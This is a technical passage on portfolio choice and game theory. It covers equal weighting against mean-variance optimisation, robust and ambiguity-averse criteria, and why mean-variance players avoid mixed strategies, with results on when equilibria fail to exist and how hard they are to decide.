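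According to *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026), a central finding of research on estimation is that errors in expected returns do far more damage than errors in covariances. Some investors therefore ignore expected returns and simply minimise the variance.

### Equal weighting

In the best-known test of these ideas, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared fourteen portfolio rules with equal weighting, which puts 1/N of the money into each of N assets. The rules included the mean-variance rule with plain sample estimates, Bayesian methods that pull the estimates towards a common value, minimum-variance portfolios, rules that ban short sales, and mixtures of these. The seven data sets covered American sectors and industries, national stock markets, and American portfolios sorted by company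 size and by the ratio of book value to market price. Each month, they estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio under each rule and recorded its return over the next month.

None of the fourteen rules was consistently better than equal weighting in Sharpe ratio, certainty equivalent or amount of trading. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data to 2023 and subtracted trading costs. The next table gives monthly Sharpe ratios from the 2006 draft and the repeated test. The "hindsight" column is for a mean-variance investor who knows the whole period's average returns and covariances in advance.

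| Assets | Data to | Mean-variance with hindsight | Mean-variance with estimates | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American sectors | 2002 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| American sectors | 2023 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| National markets | 2001 | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| National markets | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Size and book-value portfolios, with four factors | 2004 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
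| Size and book-value portfolios, with four factors | 2023 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The mean-variance investor does two or three times as well as equal weighting with hindsight, but the advantage disappears in five of the six rows when the investor has to use estimates. In the national markets, the rule's weight on the world index ranged from −80,009% to 256,461%, partly because the researchers rescaled the weights to add up to one, which produces enormous numbers when their original sum is close to zero.

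DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the mean-variance rule needs. Let S be the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and Sₑ that of equal weights. An investor who can also hold a risk-free asset gains S²/(2γ) over the risk-free rate from the best portfolio and Sₑ²/(2γ) from the right amount of the equally weighted one. If the investor knows the covariances but estimates the N means from M months of normal returns, the errors cost N/(2γM) on average. The estimated portfolio therefore beats equal weights only if

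M > N/(S² − Sₑ²).

With values typical of American shares, S = 0.15 and Sₑ = 0.12, this is 3,086 months (more than 250 years) for 25 assets and 6,173 months (more than 500 years) for 50. Both figures are higher if the covariances must also be estimated.

### Can optimisers do better?

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) blamed the short rolling samples used to estimate expected returns for cases where optimised portfolios did worse than equal weights. More than 50,000 optimised portfolios built from 13 data sets usually beat equal weights when expected returns were estimated from longer samples. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) add that the case for equal weights implies that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless.

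DeMiguel and colleagues had tried a sample that grew over time and found only a slight improvement. The newer data are more favorable to Kritzman's side. When Gelmini and Uberti let the sample grow, the plain mean-variance rule had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights in three of the six data sets. Even with the original 120 months, the twelve rules common to both studies had 19 significant wins, up from five in the original study. Chance alone would produce about seven among 72 comparisons at the 10% level. But no rule won on every data set, so an investor would have had to know in advance which one to use.

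*Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2023) explains why equal weighting is hard to beat. If one factor, such as the whole market, drives all returns and each asset's remaining risk is independent, then an equally weighted portfolio of many assets is almost the same as holding the factor, which is the best possible portfolio. In the paper's simulations, based on American data, the best annual Sharpe ratio is 0.5, and equal weights reach 0.41 with five assets and 0.49 with fifty. The paper's formula implies that a portfolio estimated from ten years of monthly data on 25 assets achieves only about 27% of the best ratio.

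Real shares do not follow a single factor exactly. Yuan and Zhou sorted the S&P 500 companies into groups by size and found that the best portfolio with hindsight had two to three times the Sharpe ratio of equal weights. Combining equal weights with an estimated portfolio could beat equal weighting alone when there were few assets relative to the sample. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that investors with modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from the mean-variance approach. Equal weighting is therefore a good choice for someone who has only a short record of returns and no other information.

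Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, show that equal weights have the lowest variance exactly when the all-ones vector is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, meaning that every asset has the same covariance with the equally weighted portfolio. A and B do not meet this condition, because their covariances with that portfolio are 0.005 and 0.02.

### Robust portfolios

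Robust optimisation, which Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski developed in the late 1990s, assumes only that the unknown quantities lie in some set and chooses the option whose worst result within that set is best. Donald Goldfarb and Garud Iyengar applied this to investment in *Robust portfolio selection problems* (2003), using confidence regions around the estimates as the sets. They showed that computing the robust portfolio takes about as much effort as computing an ordinary mean-variance one.

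The simplest set of possible mean returns gives each asset its own interval, as in MOSEK's software manual *Robust optimization*. For an investor who does not sell short, the worst case subtracts a fixed margin from each asset's expected return. Hicks suggested this allowance for risk, and it gives the investor no new reason to diversify.

An ellipsoid limits the errors jointly, so they cannot all be at their worst at once. Let e_A and e_B be the errors in the two means, and suppose that

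(e_A/σ_A)² + (e_B/σ_B)² ≤ κ²,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the assets and κ sets the size of the ellipsoid. The errors change the portfolio's expected return by

X_A e_A + X_B e_B = (X_A σ_A)(e_A/σ_A) + (X_B σ_B)(e_B/σ_B).

The right-hand side multiplies two arrows together, coordinate by coordinate. One arrow is (X_A σ_A, X_B σ_B), and its length is the portfolio's standard deviation σ. The other is (e_A/σ_A, e_B/σ_B), and its length is at most κ. The result is lowest when the arrows point in opposite directions, and it is then −κσ. The worst-case expected return is therefore E − κσ, and the robust score is

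E − κσ − (γ/2)V.

The same formula holds for correlated assets if the ellipsoid has the shape of their covariance matrix.

For the investor with γ = 4 and ten years of data, one standard error corresponds to κ = 0.32, and the robust share in B is 31% instead of 40%. A 90% confidence region gives κ = 0.68 and a share of 27%. As κ increases without limit, the share approaches 20%, the minimum-variance mix. The penalty has exactly the same effect as raising the investor's risk aversion from γ to γ + κ/σ. The robust portfolio therefore always lies on the estimated efficient frontier, and this kind of robustness cannot correct a misestimated frontier. DeMiguel and colleagues did not report separate results for a robust rule of this kind because it mixes the mean-variance and minimum-variance portfolios, both of which did poorly in their tests.

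The stock in the multi-period example had an expected return 6 percentage points above the interest rate and a standard deviation of 20%, so its Sharpe ratio was 0.3. An investor with κ = 0.32 puts nothing into it, because its worst-case expected return is below the interest rate.

The portfolio depends on the shape of the ellipsoid. Cornuéjols, Elçi and Köppe (2022) study sets that ignore correlation between the errors and find that the resulting loss of expected return can be made arbitrarily small. If the errors are also equally large for every asset, the penalty is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared shares. This penalty is smallest when the shares are equal, so an extremely cautious investor holds 50% in B.

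Distributionally robust optimisation extends the worst case from the means to the whole distribution. The investor considers every distribution within a certain distance of the recorded returns. Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal measured this distance by how far the recorded returns must move to produce the other distribution. They proved in 2012 that the robust portfolio approaches equal weights as the permitted distance grows. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) uses their result to present equal weighting as the limit of robust optimisation under extreme ambiguity. But extreme ambiguity can also lead to the minimum-variance portfolio, so the portfolio depends on which errors the investor fears.

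### Ambiguity

Economists came to worst-case reasoning through choices in which people do not know the probabilities at all. Abraham Wald introduced the maximin rule to statistics around 1940. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, sums it up as assuming the worst in the face of uncertainty. One of his examples has three options and five scenarios:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
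| Option 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Option 2 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Option 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Wald's rule selects option 1, although option 3 pays more in three of the five scenarios. The rule uses no information about which scenarios are likely.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a drawn ball is red than if it is black. But they would also rather win $100 if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both.

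Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler explained such choices in 1989 with maxmin expected utility. The decision maker has a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. In Ellsberg's urn, black may have any probability from 0 to 2/3. If utility equals money, the bet on red is worth 33.3 and the bet on black is worth 0, while the bet on red or yellow is worth 33.3 and the bet on black or yellow is worth 66.7. Both rankings match most people's choices.

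Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule by weakening von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, requiring it only when the third lottery C has known odds. They also assumed that a person who likes two bets equally likes a coin toss between them at least as much as either one. In the urn, the bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0, but a coin toss between them wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains. When utility is linear in money, the rule has the same worst-case form as a coherent measure of risk.

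### Risk aversion as doubt

The maxmin rule treats every distribution in the set as equally serious and ignores those just outside it. From the late 1990s, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a more gradual version, adapted from robust control engineering. Their decision maker has one model, P, but suspects it is only approximately right, and so imagines that nature replaces P with a worse distribution Q, subject to a penalty that grows with the difference between them.

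They measure the difference by relative entropy. If outcome i has probability pᵢ under P and qᵢ under Q,

KL(Q,P) = q₁ log(q₁/p₁) + q₂ log(q₂/p₂) + … + qₙ log(qₙ/pₙ).

This is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. The value of an uncertain amount X is the minimum, over all Q, of

E_Q[X] + (1/γ) KL(Q,P),

where E_Q is the average under Q. A higher γ makes it cheaper for nature to choose a distribution far from P, so it represents greater doubt.

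This value is exactly the exponential criterion. Let Z be the average of exp(−γX) under P, and let Q* be the distribution that gives outcome i the probability pᵢ exp(−γxᵢ)/Z. Then log pᵢ = log qᵢ* + γxᵢ + log Z. Substituting this into the relative entropy cancels E_Q[X] and leaves

(1/γ) KL(Q,Q*) − (1/γ) log Z.

Only the first part depends on Q, and its minimum is zero, reached when Q equals Q*. The minimum of the whole expression is therefore −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γX)], the certainty equivalent under the exponential criterion. For small γ this is close to E − (γ/2)V.

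With γ = 0.5, the worst-case belief for the ticket that pays 1 or 11 puts the chance of winning 11 at 0.7%. The ticket's expected value under that belief is 1.07. Adding the penalty of 1.31 for departing from the original probabilities gives the ticket's value of 2.37, up to rounding.

For normal returns, the worst-case belief keeps the variance and lowers the mean by γV, and the penalty for departing from the investor's model adds back half of that. The investor with γ = 4 and 40% in B expects a return of 9.6% with a standard deviation of 10%. The worst-case mean is 5.6%, and adding the 2-point penalty gives 7.6%, the same as the mean-variance score. The choice of portfolio therefore can't distinguish an investor who is averse to risk and certain of the model from one who is indifferent to risk and doubts the model.

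Hansen and Sargent therefore suggested choosing γ according to how hard it is to distinguish Q from P with the available data. In this example, a statistician deciding whether the mean return was 9.6% or 5.6% would be wrong 26% of the time with ten years of returns and 8% of the time with fifty. A doubt of this size is reasonable after ten years of data but harder to justify after fifty.

### Negative probabilities

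The mean-variance score is also a minimum over beliefs, but with a quadratic cost. Let m be the factor by which a new belief multiplies the probability of each outcome, so that m averages 1 under P. The cost is (E[m²] − 1)/(2γ). Because the average of m is 1, one can rearrange the sum of the expected value and the cost as

E[mX] + (E[m²] − 1)/(2γ) = E − (γ/2)V + E[(m − 1 + γ(X − E))²]/(2γ).

The last term is zero when m = 1 − γ(X − E), and the minimum is then E − (γ/2)V. But this m is negative for any outcome more than 1/γ above the mean, so the formula gives such outcomes negative probabilities, and raising their payoffs lowers the score. For the ticket with γ = 0.5, m is 3.5 for the outcome of 1 and −1.5 for the outcome of 11, so the "probabilities" are 175% and −75%.

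In 2009, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci, Aldo Rustichini and Marco Taboga proposed keeping the quadratic penalty but forbidding negative probabilities. The worst-case belief then gives the ticket zero probability of winning 11. Under that belief, the expected value is 1 and the penalty is 1, so the ticket is worth 2, and the investor prefers it to a sure payment of 1. The next table gives the ticket's value under several criteria with γ = 0.5.

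| Criterion | Cost of changing the belief | Worst-case chance of 11 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | No change allowed | 50% | 6 |
| Maxmin, chance between 30% and 70% | None inside the range | 30% | 4 |
| Exponential | Relative entropy | 0.7% | 2.37 |
| Monotone mean-variance | Quadratic, no negative probabilities | 0% | 2 |
| Mean-variance | Quadratic | −75% | −0.25 |

*Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) describes the monotone criterion in another way. The investor sets aside a non-negative amount, which can differ between outcomes, to make the mean-variance score of the rest as high as possible. For the ticket, setting aside 6 of the prize of 11 raises the score from −0.25 to 2. The investor keeps this money but gives it no value, so prizes of 5, 11 and 21 all make the ticket worth 2. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences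 with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) deals with preferences that always favour more money. One way to get them is to keep every factor m above a small positive number. If the minimum is 0.1, the ticket is worth 2.31 with a prize of 11 and 2.81 with a prize of 21.

Switching to the monotone criterion sometimes makes no difference to an investor's plan. *Continuous-Time Portfolio Choice Under Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* solves an investment problem with continuous trading and finds that the monotone and ordinary criteria have the same solutions. The one-stock model suggests why. If the investor commits to a plan, wealth approaches a target of 182 but never passes it. This target is exactly 1/γ above expected final wealth, and the ordinary criterion counts extra wealth as harmful only above that level. If prices can jump, wealth can pass the target, and the two criteria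 may then recommend different plans.

### Nature as an opponent

Papers on robust choice often call these problems games between the decision maker and nature, but nature's payoff is simply assumed to be the opposite of the decision maker's. Its "choice" therefore depends on who is choosing. Suppose an investor with γ = 4 and normal returns puts the optimal share, 37.5%, into a stock that earns 6 points above the interest rate on average. Their worst-case belief is that the stock earns nothing extra. Someone who sells short the same amount has a worst-case belief that it earns 12 points extra. The stock's actual returns do not depend on either belief. Sniedovich notes that the same mathematics can describe problems with no uncertainty at all, such as placing a depot to minimise the distance to its farthest customer.

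An opponent's payoffs may not be the reverse of the decision maker's. Suppose Row can take 3 for certain or start a joint venture that pays Row 10 if Column takes part and 0 otherwise. Under the worst-case rule, Row takes the 3. But if Column earns 5 by taking part and 1 by staying out, Column will take part, and Row gives up 7 by assuming the worst. Worst-case reasoning suits games like Row and Column's coin game, where whatever one player wins the other loses. In that game, Row's safest strategy is to show heads half the time, which is also Row's equilibrium strategy.

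If the process that generates returns stays the same, the set of plausible means shrinks as the record grows, and the robust portfolio approaches the ordinary one. A long record of an opponent's moves may be useless, however, because the opponent can change strategy once they notice that someone is exploiting the pattern.

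## Why mean-variance players avoid randomising in games

An opponent who notices a pattern in a player's moves can exploit it, so many games reward unpredictability. Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium depends on the players' willingness to randomise. Mean-variance players usually won't randomise, even though they like to diversify, so some games have no equilibrium for them.

### Splitting money and tossing a coin

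Suppose a farm's profit has a mean of 10 and a mill's has a mean of 6. The profits are independent, and each has a variance of 4. An investor could buy half of each business, or toss a fair coin to decide which one to buy whole. The expected profit is 8 either way.

| | Expected profit | Variance | Score with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farm | 10 | 4 | 9.0 |
| The mill | 6 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Half of each | 8 | 2 | 7.5 |
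| A coin toss between them | 8 | 8 | 6.0 |

If an investor owns half of a farm and half of a mill, a good year at the farm can offset a bad year at the mill. If the investor instead tosses a coin to choose one business, they bear all of its risk, plus the risk of getting the mill instead of the farm.

To compare the two in general, let options 1 and 2 have payoffs X₁ and X₂, means E₁ and E₂, and variances V₁ and V₂. If the investor puts a share w of the money into option 1 and the rest into option 2, Markowitz's formula for the variance of a portfolio rearranges to

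wV₁ + (1 − w)V₂ − w(1 − w) × Var(X₁ − X₂).

Now suppose the investor takes the whole of option 1 with probability λ and the whole of option 2 otherwise. The average square of any uncertain amount is its variance plus the square of its mean, so the average squared payoff is λ(V₁ + E₁²) + (1 − λ)(V₂ + E₂²). Subtracting the square of the overall mean, λE₁ + (1 − λ)E₂, leaves a variance of

λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂ + λ(1 − λ)(E₁ − E₂)².

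Both formulas start from the weighted average of the two variances. Splitting the money gives a variance below that average, unless the two payoffs always differ by the same amount, while tossing a coin gives one above it, unless the two means are equal. For the farm and the mill, the average is 4, so splitting gives 4 − ¼ × 8 = 2 and tossing gives 4 + ¼ × 16 = 8. Variance is therefore convex in portfolio weights, meaning that a split never has more variance than the weighted average, and concave in probabilities, meaning that a toss never has less.

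A toss therefore scores the weighted average of the two options' scores minus a penalty of (γ/2)λ(1 − λ)(E₁ − E₂)². With γ = 0.5, a coin toss between the ticket that pays 1 or 9 and a sure 1 scored a point less than either because their means are 5 and 1, which makes the penalty 0.25 × 0.25 × 16 = 1.

### When a mean-variance player will randomise

A mixed strategy picks one action at random, whereas a portfolio divides money among assets. Given the other players' strategies, each of a player's actions has a mean and a variance. If a mixture includes two actions with different means, the variance penalty makes the score follow a convex curve as the player shifts probability from one to the other. The score is highest at one end of the curve, where the player has dropped one of the two actions, so a best mixture can include only actions with equal means. Randomising between such actions adds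 no penalty, so the mixture's score is the average of their scores. Those scores must also be equal, or the player would drop the worse actions, and equal scores with equal means imply equal variances.

Dulleck and Löffler prove as a lemma that a mean-variance player randomises only between actions with the same mean and the same variance. A player who cares only about expected value needs only equal means to randomise. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) contains a more general version for players who care about several quantities. Mean-variance players fit that setting because their score depends only on the averages of two quantities, the payoff and its square.

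A game has the same pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, whether players care only about expected payoff or also about variance. If everyone else chooses a definite action, each of a player's own actions has a fixed payoff with no variance, so both kinds of player choose the action with the highest payoff. Mavronicolas and Monien (2012), in *Minimizing expectation plus variance*, note that pure equilibria carry over to players who care about variance, and Brautbar, Kearns and Syed (2010), in *Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts*, note that caring about variance creates no new ones.

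### A game without an equilibrium

In the next game, the numbers are the ducats that Column pays Row.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 2 | 0 |
| Row plays down | 0 | 1 |

No pair of fixed actions is stable. If Row plays down, Column plays left and pays nothing. Row then switches to up, Column switches to right, and Row goes back to down. If the players care only about expected value, in equilibrium Row plays up with probability 1/3 and Column plays left with probability 1/3. Up then wins Row 2 × 1/3 on average and down wins 1 × 2/3, so Row is indifferent, and Column expects to pay 2/3 whether it plays left or right.

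When Column plays left with probability 1/3, a mean-variance Row prefers down for any positive γ. Up and down have the same mean, but up has a variance of 2² × 1/3 × 2/3 = 8/9 and down has a variance of 1² × 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. If Column plays left with any other probability, the means differ and Row still does not randomise. Row therefore always plays a single action, Column's best reply to a single action is also a single action, and no pair of single actions is stable. The game has no equilibrium, even if Column cares only about expected value.

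The next table gives Row's scores with γ = 4/3, a value that makes the numbers simple.

| Chance that Column plays left | Up | Down | Even toss between up and down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 2/3 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Row plays down when the chance of left is below one half, and up when it is above. At exactly one half, Row likes up and down equally but likes randomising between them less. An expected-value player would accept any mixture at that point, which would connect the two best replies. Row's best reply instead jumps from down to up, and the graphs of the two players' best replies never meet, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

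Crawford published a game of this kind in 1990, with any two different prizes in place of 2 and 1. His argument needs one player who, when two different lotteries are equally good, prefers either to a random choice between them, whether or not variance is the reason. He also assumed that players always prefer a dominating lottery, which mean-variance players do not always do. But the proof uses this assumption only for replies to a definite action, where every payoff is certain and a mean-variance player prefers more.

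Brautbar and colleagues report that Nowak gave a two-by-two example specifically for mean-variance players in 2005. He called an equilibrium between players with such criteria a risk-sensitive equilibrium. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) still uses the term, for players who move around a network and judge their payoffs by the exponential criterion or by extreme outcomes.

How much the players gain by deviating matters, and it depends on γ. If both use the ordinary equilibrium strategies in the game above, Row gains γ/9 by switching to down, and Column gains the same by switching to right. With γ = 0.01 the gain is about a thousandth of a ducat, which few people would notice. With γ = 2 it is 0.22 ducats, a third of what Row expects to win. Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, point out that if a game has no equilibrium, there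 is some threshold amount that at least one player can always gain by deviating, so the game has no approximate equilibrium below that threshold either. They found it easy to choose prizes for which the threshold is about 10% of the game's total value when γ = 2.

Risk aversion alone does not make players avoid randomising. Under the exponential criterion, a toss between two equally good options is as good as either, because the criterion ranks options by an expected utility, so Nash's theorem applies. The theorem also applies to players who, like Roy's investor, care only about the chance of falling below a fixed level, since that chance is linear in the probabilities. Fiat and Papadimitriou show that an equilibrium always exists for players who like variance, because such players are willing to randomise. Expected shortfall, however, penalises tosses, such as the one between the bond and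 the sure loss of 80.

### Mixed equilibria that survive

In Row and Column's coin game, the mixed equilibrium holds for every γ. If Column shows heads half the time, Row wins or loses one ducat with equal chance whichever side Row shows, so both actions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Brautbar and colleagues call the variance "saturated" because Column's randomising has already raised it to the highest level the game allows, and Row cannot add to it by randomising too.

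Dulleck and Löffler found the condition for any two-by-two game. Suppose Row receives a against left and b against right by playing up, and c against left and d against right by playing down. If Column plays left with probability q, equal means require

q(a − c) = (1 − q)(d − b),

and, given equal means, equal variances require equal average squares:

q(a² − c²) = (1 − q)(d² − b²).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives a + c = b + d, so Row randomises only if Row's two possible payoffs have the same total against left as against right. In the game with prizes of 2 and 1, the totals are 2 and 1, so Row never randomises. A corresponding condition applies to Column, and in a zero-sum game the two conditions together imply a = d and b = c. Apart from changes in the size of the stakes, the coin game is therefore the only two-by-two zero-sum game with a mixed equilibrium for mean-variance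 players.

Other games can also satisfy the condition. Suppose two friends choose separately between a concert and a play. Row prefers the concert and Column the play. Each gets 3 from being together at their own favourite, 2 from being together at the other's favourite, 1 from being alone at their own favourite, and 0 from being alone at the other's. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 3/4. The concert then gives Row 3 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise, while the play gives Row 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 otherwise. Both options have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, so Row is willing to randomise, although the concert offers a small chance of a very good evening and the play a small chance of a very bad one. If being alone at one's favourite were worth 1.1 instead of 1, the mixed equilibrium would disappear, leaving only the two in which the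 friends meet for certain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already worked out when a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which neither player can change the distribution of payoffs. According to Crawford, their condition is that each payoff appears equally often in every row and every column of the table. Rock-paper-scissors meets it, with one win, one loss and one draw in every row and column. The game is also a counterexample to Dulleck and Löffler's claim that in larger games mean-variance players randomise over at most two actions, because all three actions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2/3 against an opponent who plays each a third of the time.

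Games that a player can only win or lose form a much larger exception. Let D be the gap between the two payoffs and x the player's chance of winning. The variance is D²x(1 − x), so actions with equal means automatically have equal variances. *(In)Existence of Equilibria for 2-Players, 2-Values Games with Concave Valuations* (2020) uses the same simplification to study such games. Apart from a constant, the score is

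Dx − (γ/2)D²x(1 − x),

which rises with x at every level as long as γD is at most 2. A mean-variance player then simply wants the best chance of winning, as an expected-value player does, so the two have exactly the same equilibria. If γD is above 2, the score falls at first as x rises. This is the same defect that makes a mean-variance investor refuse a free lottery ticket.

Caring about variance can also create mixed equilibria, as Mavronicolas and Monien showed in 2012. For example, Row could have a third action in the coin game that wins 10 if Column shows heads and loses 9.8 if Column shows tails. If Column shows heads half the time, this action has a mean of 0.1, so an expected-value Row would switch to it. But its variance is about 98, so a mean-variance Row with γ = 1 ignores it, and both players still show heads half the time.

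### Almost all games

Fiat and Papadimitriou argued that mixed equilibria are vanishingly rare in games between risk-averse players. They considered games in general position, meaning that no two of a player's actions ever produce the same distribution of payoffs, whatever the others do. This holds whenever all of a player's payoffs are different numbers, so adding a small random error to every payoff puts almost any game in general position. They also assumed that a player always values a random choice between two different payoff distributions at less than the weighted average of their values. Under these assumptions, any mixture of actions is worth less to the player than the best action in it, so the player would rather play that action alone.

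When the players have many actions, a random game has a pure equilibrium with a probability of about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. For mean-variance players, the other 37% of games have no equilibrium. The share without an equilibrium is lower in small games. In a random two-by-two game, each player's best reply to each of the opponent's actions is equally likely to be either action. That makes 16 equally likely patterns of replies. Only two form a cycle like the one in the game with prizes of 2 and 1, so about one game in eight has no equilibrium.

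The mean-variance score does not quite satisfy Fiat and Papadimitriou's assumption. *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (Mavronicolas and Monien, 2018) gives an example of two different distributions, each with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4.125, where a mean-variance player does not mind tossing a coin between them. This matters in the two friends' game, where the mixed equilibrium survives even though Row's four payoffs are all different.

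Brautbar and colleagues showed that if every payoff in a two-player game is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the game has no mean-variance equilibrium in which even one player randomises. Earlier authors had found individual games without an equilibrium, so it remained possible that a tiny change in the payoffs would usually restore one.

Suppose Row randomises over k actions and Column over at most k. Row's k actions must have equal means, which gives k − 1 equations for Column's probabilities. These probabilities must also sum to one, and the resulting k equations are enough to determine them from Row's payoffs. Row's actions must have equal variances too. Since their means are equal, their average squares must also be equal, which gives another k − 1 equations and determines the same probabilities from the squares of the payoffs. The two solutions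 agree only if a certain polynomial in the payoffs is zero, which has probability zero when payoffs are drawn at random. In the game with prizes of 2 and 1, let q be the probability that Column plays left. Equal means require 2q = 1 − q, so q = 1/3, but equal average squares require 4q = 1 − q, so q = 1/5.

The proof also covers players who subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance, and players who maximise a version of the Sharpe ratio. Brautbar and colleagues were surprised that the result holds for zero-sum games. Both players face the same variance in these games, yet subtracting the same amount from both scores eliminates nearly all the equilibria.

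Such games can be common in practice even though they have probability zero, because people design games with equal stakes and repeated payoffs. Any contest that ends only in a win or a loss has far more ties between payoffs than a random game. The theorem applies best to situations where many different sums of money are possible, such as competition between firms.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

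Every finite game has an equilibrium if its players maximise expected value, but with mean-variance players each game has to be checked for one. Fiat and Papadimitriou published a proof in 2010 that this check is NP-hard for two players, like planning with the mean-variance score over several periods. Mavronicolas and Monien found that the proof was flawed and in 2015 wrote to Fiat and Papadimitriou, who agreed that it "has gaps and errors" and said they believed these could be repaired but had not yet done so.

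Mavronicolas and Monien then proved by a different construction that the problem is strongly NP-hard for two players and any positive γ, meaning that it remains NP-hard even when all the numbers in the game are small. They started from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. For example, setting x and y to true satisfies both clauses of "(x or y) and (not-x or y)".

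They built a two-player game from each such formula, in which players try to keep their costs low. Each player can name a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable or a clause, or choose one of two extra actions. If both players randomise evenly over the literals made true by an assignment that satisfies the formula, each has a cost of exactly 1 whatever happens, so neither faces any variance. Neither can then do better by switching. In the example, a player who switches to the clause "not-x or y" has a cost of 0 if the opponent names x and 2 if the opponent names y. The expected cost is still 1, but the player now faces variance.

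If the players' literals leave a clause false, a player who names that clause has a cost of 0 for certain, so the players are not in equilibrium. Naming a variable that the opponent never mentions also gives a cost of 0, so in equilibrium the players must assign a value to every variable. The two extra actions contain a version of Crawford's game, so there is no equilibrium there either. The game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the formula has a solution.

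A similar result holds for games with many players and two actions each. In these games, each player is affected by certain other players, called its neighbours. Each player chooses one of two links and incurs a cost for every neighbour who chooses the same link, and this cost is higher on link 2. A player who uses link 1 with probability p adds p(1 − p) times the squared cost of a link to a neighbour's variance on that link, so it adds more variance on link 2 unless p is 0 or 1. In equilibrium, a player who randomises can therefore have only neighbours who do not randomise.

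These are worst-case results. Brautbar and colleagues proved that in almost every two-player game the only possible equilibria are pure. A computer can find these quickly by checking each pair of actions. The hard cases are games with exact ties between payoffs, like the one built from the formula.

### Do people avoid randomising?

A defender of the mean-variance rule can reply that real people do not toss coins to make decisions. Crawford mentions economists' common objection to mixed equilibria in general, that "businessmen don't randomize". Dulleck and Löffler hope their model helps explain why players in experiments often avoid mixed strategies, and cite experiments on the stag hunt.

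In a stag hunt, each of two players chooses between hunting a hare, worth 3 whatever the other does, and hunting a stag, worth 5 to each if both hunt it and 0 to a player who hunts it alone. Expected-value players have two pure equilibria and a mixed one in which each hunts the stag with probability 3/5. Mean-variance players have only the pure ones. But expected-value players also have a good reason to avoid the mixed equilibrium, because it gives each an average of 3 when both could have 5 by hunting the stag. The experiments therefore give little reason to prefer either theory. Dulleck and Löffler acknowledge in a footnote that Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found very high rates of randomisation in their experiments.

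Experiments on individual choice give more direct evidence. Coombs and Huang found that 45% of their observations were inconsistent with expected utility. Crawford reports that 59% of these showed a liking for the random mixture of two lotteries and 41% a dislike of it. Only about 18% of all observations therefore went in the direction that the mean-variance rule predicts, against 27% in the opposite direction. Three later studies, by Camerer, by Chew and Waller, and by Conlisk, also found that violations of expected utility were split roughly equally between liking and disliking randomisation. An earlier experiment by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak found that people sometimes choose to randomise, but its design could not detect a dislike of doing so.

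Even people who maximise expected utility can be expected, on theoretical grounds, to have some dislike of randomising. David Kreps and Evan Porteus studied people who have to make another decision before they learn the outcome of a lottery. Someone who must rent a flat before a coin toss determines which of two cities they will work in would rather have either job for certain, even if they like the two jobs equally. Jerry Green argued that people who like mixtures can accept a series of gambles that leaves them with a dominated gamble. These arguments support some aversion to randomising, but not the particular penalty that the mean-variance rule imposes.

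In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders studied serves in ten championship tennis matches, where the stakes are high. Servers won about as often when they served to the receiver's left as to the right, as a mixed equilibrium requires, although they switched sides too often to be truly random. But a tennis point is either won or lost, so a mean-variance server with a modest γ would mix just as an expected-value server would. The two theories differ when the prizes are unequal. If Column plays left a third of the time in the game with prizes of 2 and 1, an expected-value Row is indifferent between up and down, while a mean-variance Row plays down every time.

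## Equilibrium concepts for risk-averse players

The game with prizes of 2 and 1 has no Nash equilibrium when Row follows the mean-variance rule, so Nash's theory does not predict how anyone will play it. Since 1990, economists and computer scientists have proposed several replacements. Most assume that players do not mind the risk from their own randomizing, but they justify this assumption differently and often make different predictions.

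### Beliefs instead of coin tosses

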